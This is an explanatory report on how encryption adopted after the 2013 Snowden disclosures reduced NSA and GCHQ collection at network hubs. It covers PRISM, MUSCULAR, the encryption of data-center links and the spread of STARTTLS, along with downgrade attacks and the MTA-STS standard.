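# Encryption after the Snowden disclosures and the erosion of surveillance at network hubs

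## What the Snowden documents revealed and what encryption can hide

The Snowden disclosures were a series of press reports, starting in June 2013, based on classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied the documents and given them to journalists. The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting telephone records, e-mails, chats and web traffic on a scale that few people outside the agencies had suspected. Much of the collection took place at hubs, which are the cable landings, exchanges and large companies' servers that much of the world's traffic passes through. Over the next several years, companies and standards bodies encrypted a large part of that traffic, which made some of the collection much less useful but left some almost undisturbed.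 The episode also bears on a newer question, whether exposing an AI system that was watching traffic at a hub would be enough to blind it.

The first two news reports, on 5 and 6 June 2013, concerned different programs. In one, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, the NSA was collecting domestic telephone call records in bulk. These records are metadata, showing who called whom, when and for how long. In the other, the government was using Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the contents of e-mails and calls where it reasonably believed the target to be a foreigner outside the United States. Encryption can hide what people say on a call, but it does not eliminate the call record, because the telephone company has to know which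 number to ring.

In *Looking back at the Snowden revelations*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2019) highlights several programs that did not target particular suspects. Between 2008 and 2010, the NSA and GCHQ collected millions of still images from Yahoo Messenger webcam chats, and the NSA recorded the audio of every mobile call in the Bahamas. Green attributes this breadth to how easy the collection was, with the agency's own hardware as the main limit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gave a milder account of the Section 702 program. It reported that the government had to specify an email address or similar identifier for each target, and it found no evidence of intentional abuse. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the board reviewed one program inside the United States and Green's examples come from others.

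### Cable collection and compelled access

In July 2013 the Washington Post published a slide from the NSA's *FAA702 Operations* (2013) that divided Section 702 collection into two types. "Upstream" meant collection from "fiber cables and infrastructure as data flows past". PRISM meant collection "directly from the servers" of nine US services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. The NSA told its analysts to use both. Another slide in *FAA702 Operations* compares the two on access to stored communications and on real-time collection. They differ in stored communications because a mail server may hold years of old messages, while a cable carries only the data passing through it at the time.

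The Post's report, *The NSA slide you haven't seen*, noted at the time that many of the companies disputed the phrase about their servers. The oversight board's later description of PRISM supports them on this narrow point. The government sends a company a "selector", such as an e-mail address, and the company must hand over the communications to and from it. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify each year which categories of foreign intelligence they want. A special court approves the certifications and the rules for choosing targets, but does not see the targets' names. Nothing in this procedure requires the NSA to access a company's servers directly, though that makes little difference to the person whose mail the company hands over.

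PRISM is the standard example of compelled access, in which a legal order makes a company hand over data it can read. Cable collection copies traffic from a line or an exchange, with or without the knowledge of the company whose data it is. The government also used legal compulsion for upstream collection under Section 702, but it compelled the carriers that run the internet's backbone, such as AT&T. Companies such as Google and Yahoo, whose users' messages passed along the lines, did not receive those orders and had no chance to contest them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) adds that the NSA gathered data at exchange points and at the stations where undersea cables come ashore. This gave the agency a second source besides PRISM and, in places, a view of companies' internal traffic without their consent. The MUSCULAR program, for example, tapped private lines between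 data centers. The Guardian reported in June 2013 that Britain's GCHQ was copying traffic from transatlantic cables.

Upstream collection depended heavily on readable text. Besides messages to and from a target, the NSA acquired messages that merely contained the target's address in the body. Equipment on the line can find such an address only if it can read the body of a passing e-mail. Encrypting the connection between the two mail servers prevents this search, but it doesn't affect orders requiring the mail provider to hand over messages.

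### How two machines come to share a secret

Encryption turns plaintext, or readable content, into data that looks random to anyone without the key, a long secret number. A fast cipher encrypts most of the data, using the same key to scramble and restore it. Two machines that have never been in contact therefore need to share a key, even though someone may be copying everything sent over the only line between them.

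Public-key agreement lets two machines settle on a secret number over a line that someone else is copying. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the classic version in 1976. In an example with small numbers, both machines start from two public numbers, 2 and 19. Ana's phone picks a secret number, 7, raises 2 to the 7th power, divides by 19 and sends the remainder, 14. The other machine picks 11 as its secret, does the same calculation and sends 15. Ana's phone then raises 15 to the 7th power, the other machine raises 14 to the 11th, and each takes the remainder after dividing by 19. Both get 13, because 2 to the 7th, raised to the 11th, equals 2 to the 11th, raised to the 7th. Someone copying the line has seen 2, 19, 14 and 15, but not 7, 11 or 13. To get the shared number, that person must work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 14. This takes a minute on paper with 19, but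 there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to do it in a useful time with numbers hundreds of digits long.

Both machines derive a session key from the shared number, use it for one connection, and then discard it. If the secret numbers are also new for each connection, the connection has forward secrecy, meaning that someone who later steals the server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt previously recorded traffic.

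Key agreement does not establish who is at the other end. An eavesdropper able to alter traffic could agree on one key with Ana's phone and another with the server, then read everything while passing it along. Certificates are designed to prevent this. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organization that phones and browsers trust in advance, vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The server signs its part of the exchange with the matching private key, and Ana's phone checks the signature and the certificate. A tap that only copies traffic cannot carry out this attack, so encryption keeps it from reading the content even if no certificates are checked.

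Transport encryption protects data between two adjacent machines on a route, such as a phone and a provider's server. The standard protocol for it is TLS, and web traffic carried over TLS is HTTPS. The provider decrypts the data it receives. In end-to-end encryption, the two users' phones establish the keys instead, and the provider relays the data without having a key to decrypt it.

### A message from Ana to Ben

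Suppose Ana sends Ben "Meet at six" through a messaging service. The message travels from her phone over a cable to the provider's server, waits there until Ben's phone is online, and then travels over another cable to him.

Without encryption, a tap on either cable reveals the sentence, the sender, the recipient and the time. With transport encryption, Ana's phone and the server share one key, and the server and Ben's phone share another. The server decrypts the message, identifies Ben as the recipient, and encrypts it again for the second leg. A tap on Ana's side shows that her phone exchanged a small amount of data with the provider, and when. It does not show Ben's name, although someone tapping both legs might connect the two phones by matching times and sizes. With end-to-end encryption, Ana's phone encrypts the sentence with a key that only the two phones can compute, and most services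 then add transport encryption.

| Who is watching | No encryption | Transport encryption | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the cable between Ana and the provider | Text, sender, recipient, time | That Ana's phone contacted the provider, when, and how much data passed | The same as with transport encryption, if the service uses both |
| The provider | Text and metadata | Text and metadata | Metadata only |
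| Someone holding Ben's unlocked phone | Text and metadata | Text and metadata | Text and metadata |

Compelled access belongs in the provider's row, since a provider can be ordered to hand over whatever it can read. Transport encryption therefore doesn't protect messages from PRISM, but end-to-end encryption protects them a good deal, with some exceptions. If Ben's phone uploads a backup that the provider can open, the provider can read the text again. Ana's phone also normally gets Ben's public key from the provider, which could substitute its own key, either dishonestly or under orders. Some apps let users compare codes in person to check for this.

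Green recalls that in 2013 vast portions of communication were in plaintext. Google was among the few large companies that used HTTPS by default, and even it made major exceptions. Most text messages had poor encryption or none. The main exception was Apple, which had adopted end-to-end encryption early.

### Ways around the mathematics

The documents also showed that the NSA was working to weaken encryption itself. It spent $250 million a year on what it called the SIGINT Enabling Project. Green summarizes the project's purpose as getting past commercial encryption by any means, including inserting flaws into products and standards. The clearest case is Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST had endorsed. Key agreement relies on secret random numbers, so a watcher who can predict that Ana's phone will pick 7 doesn't have to solve the difficult sum.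 Two researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, had pointed out the possible back door several years before the leaks, but their warning had little effect. Green concludes that the NSA appears to have planted it deliberately. RSA Security used Dual EC in its software, and Juniper Networks used it in its firewalls, where unknown hackers later took over the back door for their own use.

Other slides indicated that the NSA was decrypting TLS connections on a vast scale, but not how. Green mentions theories about this without endorsing one. Counts of encrypted traffic therefore give an upper limit on how much traffic a well-funded agency cannot read, and the actual amount is not public.

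The mathematics behind encryption has also become less certain. In July 2026 Green, quoted in Willison (2026), described a historic move from the older public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, to "post-quantum" ones that rest on different mathematical problems. Anthropic's researchers had just published AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of the kind that uses session keys. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat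 to the public and say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, but they urge a faster move to post-quantum methods, so the weaknesses probably lie in key agreement or signatures more than in ciphers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

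This matters most when watchers store messages they cannot yet read. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. A recording of Ana's message includes the numbers 14 and 15. If someone later finds a fast way to get from 14 back to 7, they can decrypt the recording even though the session key was thrown away.

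### The panopticon effect

Farrell and Newman argue that one country's agencies could reach so much traffic because it passes through a few hubs. Networks tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections, and the resulting hubs are very hard to avoid. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic travels over roughly 300 cables. A state with physical access to a hub, or legal authority over it, can learn what others are doing by watching what passes through. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could see everyone. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said of the traffic passing through the United States, "This is a home game for us." Farrell and Newman distinguish the panopticon effect from the chokepoint effect, which is the power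 to cut others off. On the internet, the United States used the first heavily and largely refrained from using the second.

They expect the targets of such power to respond. States that are targeted, or fear they will be, may isolate themselves from the network, try to turn its effects against the stronger party, or reshape it to reduce their exposure. Companies may also pull away once the burden of state control outweighs the network's value to them. Drezner argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a state that abuses a hub puts the hub's central place at risk. He expects work-arounds to be more likely where technology changes easily and less likely where it requires huge fixed investment.

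Encryption fits these predictions only loosely. It most resembles reshaping the network, but the cables and the big companies can stay where they are. Encryption changes software, which is far cheaper to replace than an undersea cable, so on Drezner's reasoning one would look here for a fast response. Many of those who made the change were also American companies, whereas the theory is mainly about rival states. In describing what followed the 2013 disclosures, Farrell and Newman list legal reforms that partly limited the US government's access to its citizens' data and a presidential directive meant to reassure allies, but they do not mention encryption.

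Their other main case, SWIFT, shows that exposure does not always end surveillance. Banks use SWIFT to send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained its records through subpoenas, and the New York Times revealed the program in June 2006. European politicians protested, but the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted the arrangement so long as Washington shared the results. In 2017 the European Commission was still calling the program important and efficient. SWIFT held records it could hand over, and the banks had no comparable service to move to.

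### What "neutralized" means

A watching position is neutralized to the extent that the watcher can no longer read the traffic passing through it. The measure has two parts, the unreadable share of traffic and the time it took after disclosure to reach that share. If T is the amount of some kind of traffic passing a hub and R is the amount the watcher can read, the share is 1 − R/T. Suppose Ana's provider carried 100 million messages a day in June 2013, all in plaintext, and by June 2015 transport encryption covered 90 million of them. The cable tap would then be 90 percent neutralized after two years. The provider could still read every message, and any agency able to serve an order on it could still obtain them, so their positions would be 0 percent neutralized.

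The measure therefore needs a named watcher. It also needs a starting level, because traffic that was already unreadable in June 2013 was not encrypted in response to the disclosures. The measure covers only content, so a tap that is 100 percent neutralized may still yield a full record of which machines were in contact. The response time runs from the date the surveillance became public to the date the traffic was protected. A company's announcement of a plan falls between those dates, sometimes years before most users have the protection, particularly where it is not on by default.

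## Links between companies' own data centers

In 2013 Google and Yahoo kept their users' data in data centers on four continents, connected by thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. Keeping copies of an account at several sites guards against data loss and slow service, but the sites must constantly send one another updates to keep the copies the same. Some transfers are much larger than these updates. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post told PBS NewsHour that a user in Boise might log on to a server in Finland that gets its information from South America, and that five years of e-mail could cross the wire in one package. An eavesdropper can therefore learn more from a link between data centers, which may carry a user's entire mailbox, than from the user's own connection, which carries the messages the user is reading and writing that day.

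Google had encrypted the connection between Gmail users and its servers by default since 2010. A server at the edge of Google's network decrypted the data so that other systems could sort, search and store it. The data then traveled in plaintext, including over the fiber to other data centers. The digital rights group EFF thought the companies had probably left these links unencrypted because they considered private lines secure. That belief was reasonable, since the companies had bought or leased the fiber for their exclusive use, and guards and biometric checks protected the buildings at each end. Encryption also tends to add delay, as Miller (2013) noted in *Google Boosting Encryption Between Data Centers*, and Google's data-center team cared a great deal about speed.

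The weak point was the cables between data centers, which often belonged to other companies. Perlroth and Markoff report in *NSA may have tapped data on cables* that people who knew the two companies' infrastructure believed the agencies had gained access through fiber owned by carriers such as Verizon, BT, Vodafone and Level 3. Level 3, which reportedly supplied Google's cables, responded that it complied with the laws of each country where it operated. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link* took this response as a strong hint that the company had given access under an order it could not discuss, but this is speculation.

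Yahoo's users were more exposed than Google's because Yahoo Mail did not use HTTPS by default until January 2014. Anyone tapping an ordinary internet line could therefore read much of their mail without access to a private link. Soltani (2014), in *Security at the Mercy of Advertising*, uses this to explain an NSA slide showing that the agency had collected 444,743 addresses from Yahoo, compared with 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail.

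### How MUSCULAR worked

On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying the traffic on these private links under a program called MUSCULAR. The Post's article, which The Tico Times reprinted as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, describes the data's path from the cable to the NSA's headquarters.

The agencies first copied the entire flow of data on the fiber. According to slides from the NSA's *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems* (2013), the tap was at a "large international access" in the United Kingdom and began in July 2009. Its equipment could take in 10 gigabits a second, and an upgrade in May 2010 doubled that. GCHQ sent everything into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic before newer data replaced it.

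Google and Yahoo moved data between their sites in their own formats, so the NSA built tools to decode the data after collecting it. Apart from the NSA's own descriptions, these formats were the Post's main evidence that the tap was inside the companies' networks. Gellman explained that the documents showed data in forms that never appear on the public internet.

Filters then picked out what the NSA wanted. The NSA tried to discard traffic from Google's web crawler, for example, because a crawler only copies public web pages. GCHQ allowed the NSA to contribute 100,000 selectors, or search terms, more than twice the number in use under PRISM. The data that passed the filters went to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. An accounting dated 9 January 2013 listed 181,280,466 new records from the previous 30 days. Some were only metadata, and others contained text, audio or video. The Post observed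 that 100,000 search terms could not easily account for so many records, which leaves some doubt about how closely the filters kept to particular targets.

Even so, the NSA kept only a small part of the traffic that passed. It allowed the tap to store 60 gigabytes a day in its content database, according to notes dated 28 February 2013 (NSA 2013). A tap running at 20 gigabits a second all day would take in 216,000 gigabytes, 3,600 times as much.

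According to the same notes, Yahoo had been moving entire mailboxes between sites since July 2012, and these made up a quarter of the 60 gigabytes. The NSA did not know why Yahoo was moving them and could not predict whose mailbox would come next. Analysts complained that old mail was diluting their work, and in a sample of about 10,000 messages, more than half were over six months old. Officials proposed to stop forwarding the older messages, partly because they could retrieve "the exact same data" on demand with an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

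The best-known document from the program is a hand-drawn sketch in an NSA presentation titled "Google Cloud Exploitation". It shows the public internet on one side and Google's internal network on the other, with a smiley face and a note between them that encryption is "added and removed here!" Two engineers with close ties to Google burst into profanity when they saw it. EFF found the sketch somewhat encouraging, because an agency that could easily remove TLS would not need to go around it. The leaked slides about large-scale TLS decryption do not rule out that the NSA found TLS hard to remove, since the decryption may have worked on only some connections or taken more effort than reading plaintext.

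The location of the tap also mattered legally. Outside the United States, the NSA worked under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, and could presume that people using a foreign link were foreigners. In 2011 the surveillance court had ruled that similar but much smaller collection from cables on American soil was illegal. In its replies to the Post, the NSA did not deny that it was copying data from the links. Its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was not authorized to enter companies' data centers, but the Post had not alleged that it did. A spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* denied that the agency collected "vast quantities" of Americans' data in this way.

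### What June prompted and what October prompted

Google was already working to encrypt the traffic between its data centers when MUSCULAR was revealed in October 2013. *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, a Washington Post story of 6 September 2013 carried by HeraldNet, reported that the company had approved the project in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, when the reports about PRISM threatened its reputation. Eric Grosse, Google's vice president for security engineering, called the contest with government agencies "an arms race". Google expected to finish soon, months ahead of schedule.

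In early November the Post published more slides with details of Google's internal traffic. Mike Hearn, a Google security engineer, responded that the traffic they showed was "now all encrypted", in a post quoted in Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*. He was writing in a personal capacity, as iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links* noted. Google itself announced on 20 March 2014, in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* (Lidzborski, 2014), that it was encrypting every Gmail message as it moved between data centers, and that this had become a top priority after "last summer's revelations". The statement covered Gmail but not the search queries, videos and browsing histories that also traveled between Google's sites.

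When the Post's story appeared in October, Yahoo had announced no plan to encrypt the links between its data centers. It had already promised to encrypt e-mail, according to Liedtke (2013) in *Yahoo vows to encrypt all its users' personal data*, but it did not commit to encrypting the links until 18 November, 19 days after the story. The Next Web's *Yahoo follows Google in protecting user data* (2013) gave the deadline as the end of March 2014. Yahoo met that deadline, and its new security chief, Alex Stamos, reported in *Status Update* that traffic between its data centers was "fully encrypted as of March 31".

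The Post's report did not name Microsoft as a target, but on 4 December the company's general counsel, Brad Smith (2013), promised in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* to encrypt customer content moving between data centers for all its main services by the end of 2014. He wrote that Microsoft had "no direct evidence" of a breach and was already encrypting some of this traffic, including traffic for most of its Office 365 business software.

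In a speech in Berlin in May 2014, Smith (2014) explained why the October report had such an effect. Over the summer, companies had read that the NSA held an enormous amount of data, but they knew they had answered relatively few legal orders and could not reconcile the two facts. According to the Post's story, the agencies had also been taking data without asking, which would explain the difference. Smith called the story a "political earthquake" for the industry and said Microsoft had to assume that someone had probably tapped its lines too.

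| Company | Announcement | Target | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 September 2013 | "Soon" | Early November 2013 for the traffic in the leaked slides; 20 March 2014 for all Gmail messages |
| Yahoo | 18 November 2013 | End of March 2014 | 31 March 2014 for all traffic between data centers |
| Microsoft | 4 December 2013 | End of 2014 | Still under way on 1 July 2014 |

Microsoft's finishing date is less clear than the other two. *Advancing our encryption and transparency efforts*, which Microsoft published in July 2014, described the company as "in the midst" of the work. It listed milestones for mail to other providers and connections to the company's file storage service, but gave no date for the data-center links.

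Yahoo took 152 days to protect its links after the tap became public on 30 October, and Google took at most 141 days to protect Gmail. Google had approved its project at least ten months before the tap became public, so Yahoo's five months are the better guide to how quickly a large company could act once it knew about the tap, although Yahoo may have done some preparation before its announcement. All these dates rest on the companies' own statements. Google would not tell the Post how many data centers were involved, what the work cost or exactly which technology it was using, so an outsider could not calculate what share of its internal traffic was unencrypted when the reports began.

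The comparison suggests that the general alarm in June was enough to hurry a company that already knew about the problem, while Yahoo and Microsoft made their commitments on data-center links only after the Post described this tap, both within five weeks. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, and Microsoft's case is less clear than Yahoo's because of its existing encryption.

### Why the companies could move quickly

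A company that owns both data centers controls the machines at both ends of the link, so it can install encryption and share keys between them without asking users to update a browser or change a setting. The carrier that owns the fiber doesn't have to cooperate either, since it carries encrypted data the same way as plaintext. The work still took a good deal of engineering, particularly for companies with many services and hundreds of millions of users, but nobody outside the company could delay it. In his announcement, Smith gave a deadline for traffic between Microsoft's own data centers, but for e-mail going to another provider he could say only that Microsoft was working with other companies to protect it.

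The companies also had money at stake, because most of their users could go elsewhere. The day after the Post's report, according to DW, the German journalists' union DJV warned its members against using Google or Yahoo for research or digital communication. Smith began his announcement with customers' "serious concerns" about surveillance, and his Berlin speech was largely about rebuilding trust. Besides encryption, Microsoft promised European business customers that it could keep their content in European data centers, and that it would go to court if the US government demanded data held only abroad. Smith recalled that the Post had given the court promise one paragraph, but that in January the ability to store data outside the United States became a front-page story in the Financial Times.

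Commercial pressure only partly explains the timing. Yahoo had a reputation to protect in June, when the first reports named it as part of PRISM, but in October it still hadn't announced a plan to encrypt its links. The Post's story showed where the company was vulnerable, and it made the problem personal for some engineers. Grosse had already called resistance to government surveillance "a point of personal honor", and Hearn was openly furious in his post.

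### What the tap lost

Encrypting a link between data centers hides more than encrypting Ana's own connection, where an eavesdropper can still see that she is contacting Gmail. Someone tapping the link between two Google sites can see only that the sites are exchanging data, and how much. The names of Ana and Ben, the time of the message and its text are inside the encrypted stream, mixed with the traffic of millions of other people. MUSCULAR should therefore have lost most of its metadata as well as the content.

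The effect of encryption on the tap is an inference from how encryption works. Snowden copied his documents before June 2013, so they cannot show what happened afterward. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Hearn's remark that encryption had "ruined" the agencies' work on understanding Google's traffic. He was in a position to know that Google had encrypted it, but he could not see what the NSA was still collecting. Other methods, such as stealing keys or breaking into individual machines, might have let the agency read some of the traffic again. EFF suggested that companies consider encrypting data even between machines inside one building, in case an attacker took over the equipment connecting them.

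Christopher Soghoian, a computer security expert at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Post in September 2013 that the NSA would get into a system if it really wanted to, but that the purpose of encryption was "making dragnet surveillance impossible". The inference that encryption stopped the NSA from reading traffic on these links is strong for dragnet surveillance and much weaker for any one person the agency was determined to watch. Reading everything on a link requires either a way to break the encryption or a steady supply of the companies' keys, and nothing in the leaked documents shows that the NSA had either for the newly encrypted links.

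Google and Yahoo could also still read their users' mail. The Post's September story made clear that Google's project would therefore have no effect on court orders or valid national security requests. The NSA had itself described a legal order as an equivalent source for old Yahoo mail. But such an order could not fully replace the tap, because it covers particular accounts and the company knows about it. Smith's stated aim was to make governments use "legal process rather than technological brute force", and encrypting the links could achieve that while leaving companies able to read the mail they stored. Microsoft's *When transparency alone isn’t enough* (March 2015) also called on governments to commit not to hack technology companies for data, and complained that the US executive branch was still silent about the practice.

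## E-mail passed between providers

Google could encrypt the links between its own data centers on its own. But a message from a Gmail user to a Yahoo user also has to travel between the two companies' servers, and it can be encrypted there only if both companies support it. Long (2014), writing in *Transparency Report* for the team that delivers Gmail's messages, said "Gmail can't do it alone". The NSA could read unencrypted mail between the companies' servers through its upstream collection.

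### How one server hands over a message

Suppose Ana e-mails Ben, who uses a different provider. Her phone sends the message to her provider's server. That server uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to find which machine receives mail for Ben's domain. It then looks up that machine's numerical address, connects to it and passes the message on.

The two servers communicate using SMTP, a 1981 protocol that originally had no encryption. STARTTLS, an extension introduced in 2002, lets them switch an open connection to TLS before the message is sent. Ben's server first lists the extensions it supports. If STARTTLS is on the list, Ana's server sends the command "STARTTLS", the servers agree on a key, and Ana's server sends the message encrypted. If STARTTLS is missing, or the attempt to set up encryption fails, Ana's server normally sends the message in plaintext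 without warning her.

Opportunistic encryption let providers adopt STARTTLS gradually, since a server that required encryption in 2002 could have delivered very little mail.

Opportunistic encryption works against passive interception, in which someone copies traffic without changing it. It can fail against active interception, in which someone alters, blocks or inserts traffic. An active attacker can delete the receiving server's offer to encrypt, so that the sending server delivers the e-mail unencrypted.

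| Step | No interference | Attacker on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's server lists its extensions | The list reaches Ana's server with STARTTLS on it | The attacker deletes STARTTLS from the list |
| Ana's server reads the list | It asks for encryption | It finds no offer of encryption |
| Ana's server sends the message | Encrypted | In plaintext |
| Someone copying the line sees | Data that looks random | "Meet at six" and both e-mail addresses |

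The attacker can also leave the list unchanged and overwrite the command from Ana's server with eight X's. Ben's server rejects the unknown command, and Ana's server falls back to plaintext.

Certificates do not prevent this, because Ben's server never presents one. They could stop an attacker who allows encryption but impersonates Ben's server, if Ana's server refuses to deliver when the certificate is wrong. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) lists the sender's options as using the untrusted certificate anyway, falling back to plaintext, or refusing to send. Most senders use the certificate so that the mail gets delivered.

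### How quickly encryption spread

In June 2014, Google began publishing the share of e-mail between Gmail and other providers that was encrypted. Liedtke (2014) reported those figures and the ones for the previous December. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, used Gmail's connection logs to track how the share changed into 2015. The latest figures come from the security company Adaptive Security, whose *How to Encrypt Email in Gmail* (2026) cites Google's report.

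| Date | Sent from Gmail | Received by Gmail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 39% | 27% | Liedtke |
| January 2014 | 52% | 33% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Early June 2014 | 65% | 50% | Liedtke |
| April 2015 | 80% | 60% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| August 2026 | About 99% | Virtually 100% | Adaptive Security |

The rise from 39 to 52 percent between December and January may partly reflect which days each source used, since the outgoing share was back down to 47 percent on 10 May. It is also unclear how much of this mail was already encrypted when the disclosures began, because there is no figure for June 2013. Even so, nearly 23 months after the first reports, an agency using a passive tap could not read about four-fifths of the mail leaving Gmail for other providers unless it could break TLS, though it could still read about two-fifths of the mail coming in.

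These percentages cover only part of the world's e-mail. Google's *Email Encryption FAQs* says that they count message recipients and exclude spam and mail between two Google accounts. They also exclude incoming mail from servers with missing or inconsistent DNS entries, which may be the servers least likely to encrypt. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* reports a much lower figure from the network company Cloudflare, 76.8 percent of the mail it routed in the third quarter of 2026.

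Facebook measured the same change from the sender's side, using the notification e-mails it sends to its users. According to the company's post, quoted in Mill's *Facebook on the state of STARTTLS* (2014), 58 percent of these messages were encrypted in May 2014. The August figure was 95 percent, which counts only messages sent with forward secrecy to a server with a valid certificate, according to Threatpost's *Close to All Facebook Outbound Notification Emails Encrypted*. The two figures are not directly comparable, although Computerworld compared them. In May, only 28.6 percent of messages were encrypted and sent to a server with a valid certificate. The total encrypted share therefore rose by at least 37 percentage points in three months, and the share with valid certificates more than tripled.

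### Why a few providers could move the total

Facebook credited much of this rise to Microsoft and Yahoo. Facebook's servers already offered encryption, so all notifications to a large provider's users were encrypted as soon as that provider turned on STARTTLS. If two providers receive 40 of every 100 notifications and neither supports STARTTLS, the encrypted share cannot exceed 60 percent, however many small providers support it. Facebook's May figures fit this pattern, with 76 percent of the receiving servers' hostnames supporting STARTTLS but only 58 percent of the messages encrypted.

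Gmail's traffic shows a similar jump. Between 10 and 30 May 2014, the encrypted share of its outgoing mail rose from 47 to 71 percent, which Durumeric and colleagues think was probably due to Yahoo and Outlook. Microsoft had told EFF of its plan for Outlook.com by 16 December 2013, and EFF's *Encrypt The Web Report* recorded the work as done on 2 July 2014. In June, though, while Microsoft was still calling its rollout unfinished, more than 90 percent of mail from Gmail to Hotmail addresses was already encrypted, according to Google figures published by WRAL TechWire.

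Comcast and Verizon were both below 1 percent in the same table. Comcast told reporters that it planned to start encrypting mail to and from Gmail within weeks, and Verizon had no immediate comment. Both supported STARTTLS in both directions when Durumeric and colleagues tested them for their 2015 study. Publishing each provider's share may have helped by showing customers which companies were delaying encryption, but Comcast may have made its plan before the publicity.

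The two owners did not need to negotiate or switch on the same day. Google could offer STARTTLS years before Comcast without losing mail, and the connection became encrypted as soon as Comcast supported it too. The automatic fallback to plaintext made this possible, but it also meant that encryption could stop without anyone noticing. In October 2014, after researchers disclosed a flaw called POODLE in an old version of the encryption protocol, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73 to 50 percent within days, and the affected mail was delivered in plaintext. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators misconfigured their servers while trying to turn off the old version.

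### What the 2015 study found outside the large providers

Durumeric and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, combined 16 months of Gmail's connection logs with a survey of the mail servers of the million most popular websites. Of the 792,494 domains with working mail servers in April 2015, 81.8 percent supported STARTTLS. But of the 877 domains to which Gmail most often sent mail, only 58 percent accepted every message over an encrypted connection.

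Default settings explain part of the gap. Postfix and qmail, two widely used mail server programs, sent everything in plaintext unless an administrator configured them otherwise. All five programs the researchers tested fell back to plaintext when STARTTLS was unavailable.

Mail servers often repeat an invalid command back to the sender, and the researchers used this to find networks that were removing the offer. From the University of Michigan, they sent "STARTTLS" to servers across the internet. If a server repeated "XXXXXXXX", something on the route had probably changed the command. They also looked for altered lists of extensions. Together the two methods identified 41,405 affected servers, probably an undercount because most servers did not repeat the command and some were unreachable from Michigan.

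The researchers then checked how much of Gmail's incoming mail came from these servers during one week in April 2015. The worldwide share was small, but it exceeded 20 percent in seven countries.

| Country | Share of mail to Gmail affected by stripping |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 96.1% |
| Iraq | 25.6% |
| Papua New Guinea | 25.0% |
| Nepal | 24.3% |
| Kenya | 24.1% |
| Uganda | 23.3% |
| Lesotho | 20.3% |

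These figures do not show that seven governments were spying on e-mail. Cisco advertised firewalls that replace the STARTTLS command with X's to inspect mail, and an administrator might turn this feature on without realizing its effect. Among the 423 networks where every mail server was affected, 43 percent belonged to corporations and 7 percent to governments. Whatever the motive, once a firewall has removed the encryption, anyone with a passive tap farther along the route can read the message.

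Stripping is still less attractive than passive tapping to an agency that wants to stay hidden. A passive tap copies light from a fiber without changing the traffic, whereas stripping requires equipment that can alter messages in transit and leaves traces, which researchers on one university campus found around the world. The spread of STARTTLS therefore made reading mail in bulk harder and riskier, even where it could not stop an active attacker.

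The study found another active method in use, in which a DNS server gives a false address for the recipient's mail server so that the message goes to the wrong machine. This affected far less mail, at most 0.08 percent of Gmail's incoming messages from any one country. Encryption alone doesn't prevent it, because the sender may set up an encrypted connection to the wrong machine.

### Making encryption mandatory

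A sender can resist both attacks if it knows in advance that Ben's provider always supports encryption and how to recognize the right server. Two standards supply this information.

With DANE, Ben's provider publishes a DNS record identifying its server's public key, and a sender that finds the record must encrypt and check the key. An attacker who could forge the record would defeat the scheme, so DANE depends on DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS entries. APNIC reported in 2024 that only about 5 percent of domains used DNSSEC, and Gmail did not support it.

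MTA-STS avoids this dependence by using the certificates that already protect websites. The owner of Ben's domain publishes a short DNS entry announcing a policy and puts the policy on an HTTPS website. The policy lists the permitted mail servers and sets how long senders should remember it. In "enforce" mode, a sender must refuse to deliver if it cannot make an encrypted connection to a listed server with a valid certificate. An attacker who deletes the offer of STARTTLS then blocks the message instead of exposing it. In "testing" mode, the sender may deliver anyway. An attacker might still hide the policy when a sender first contacts a domain, before the sender has saved a copy.

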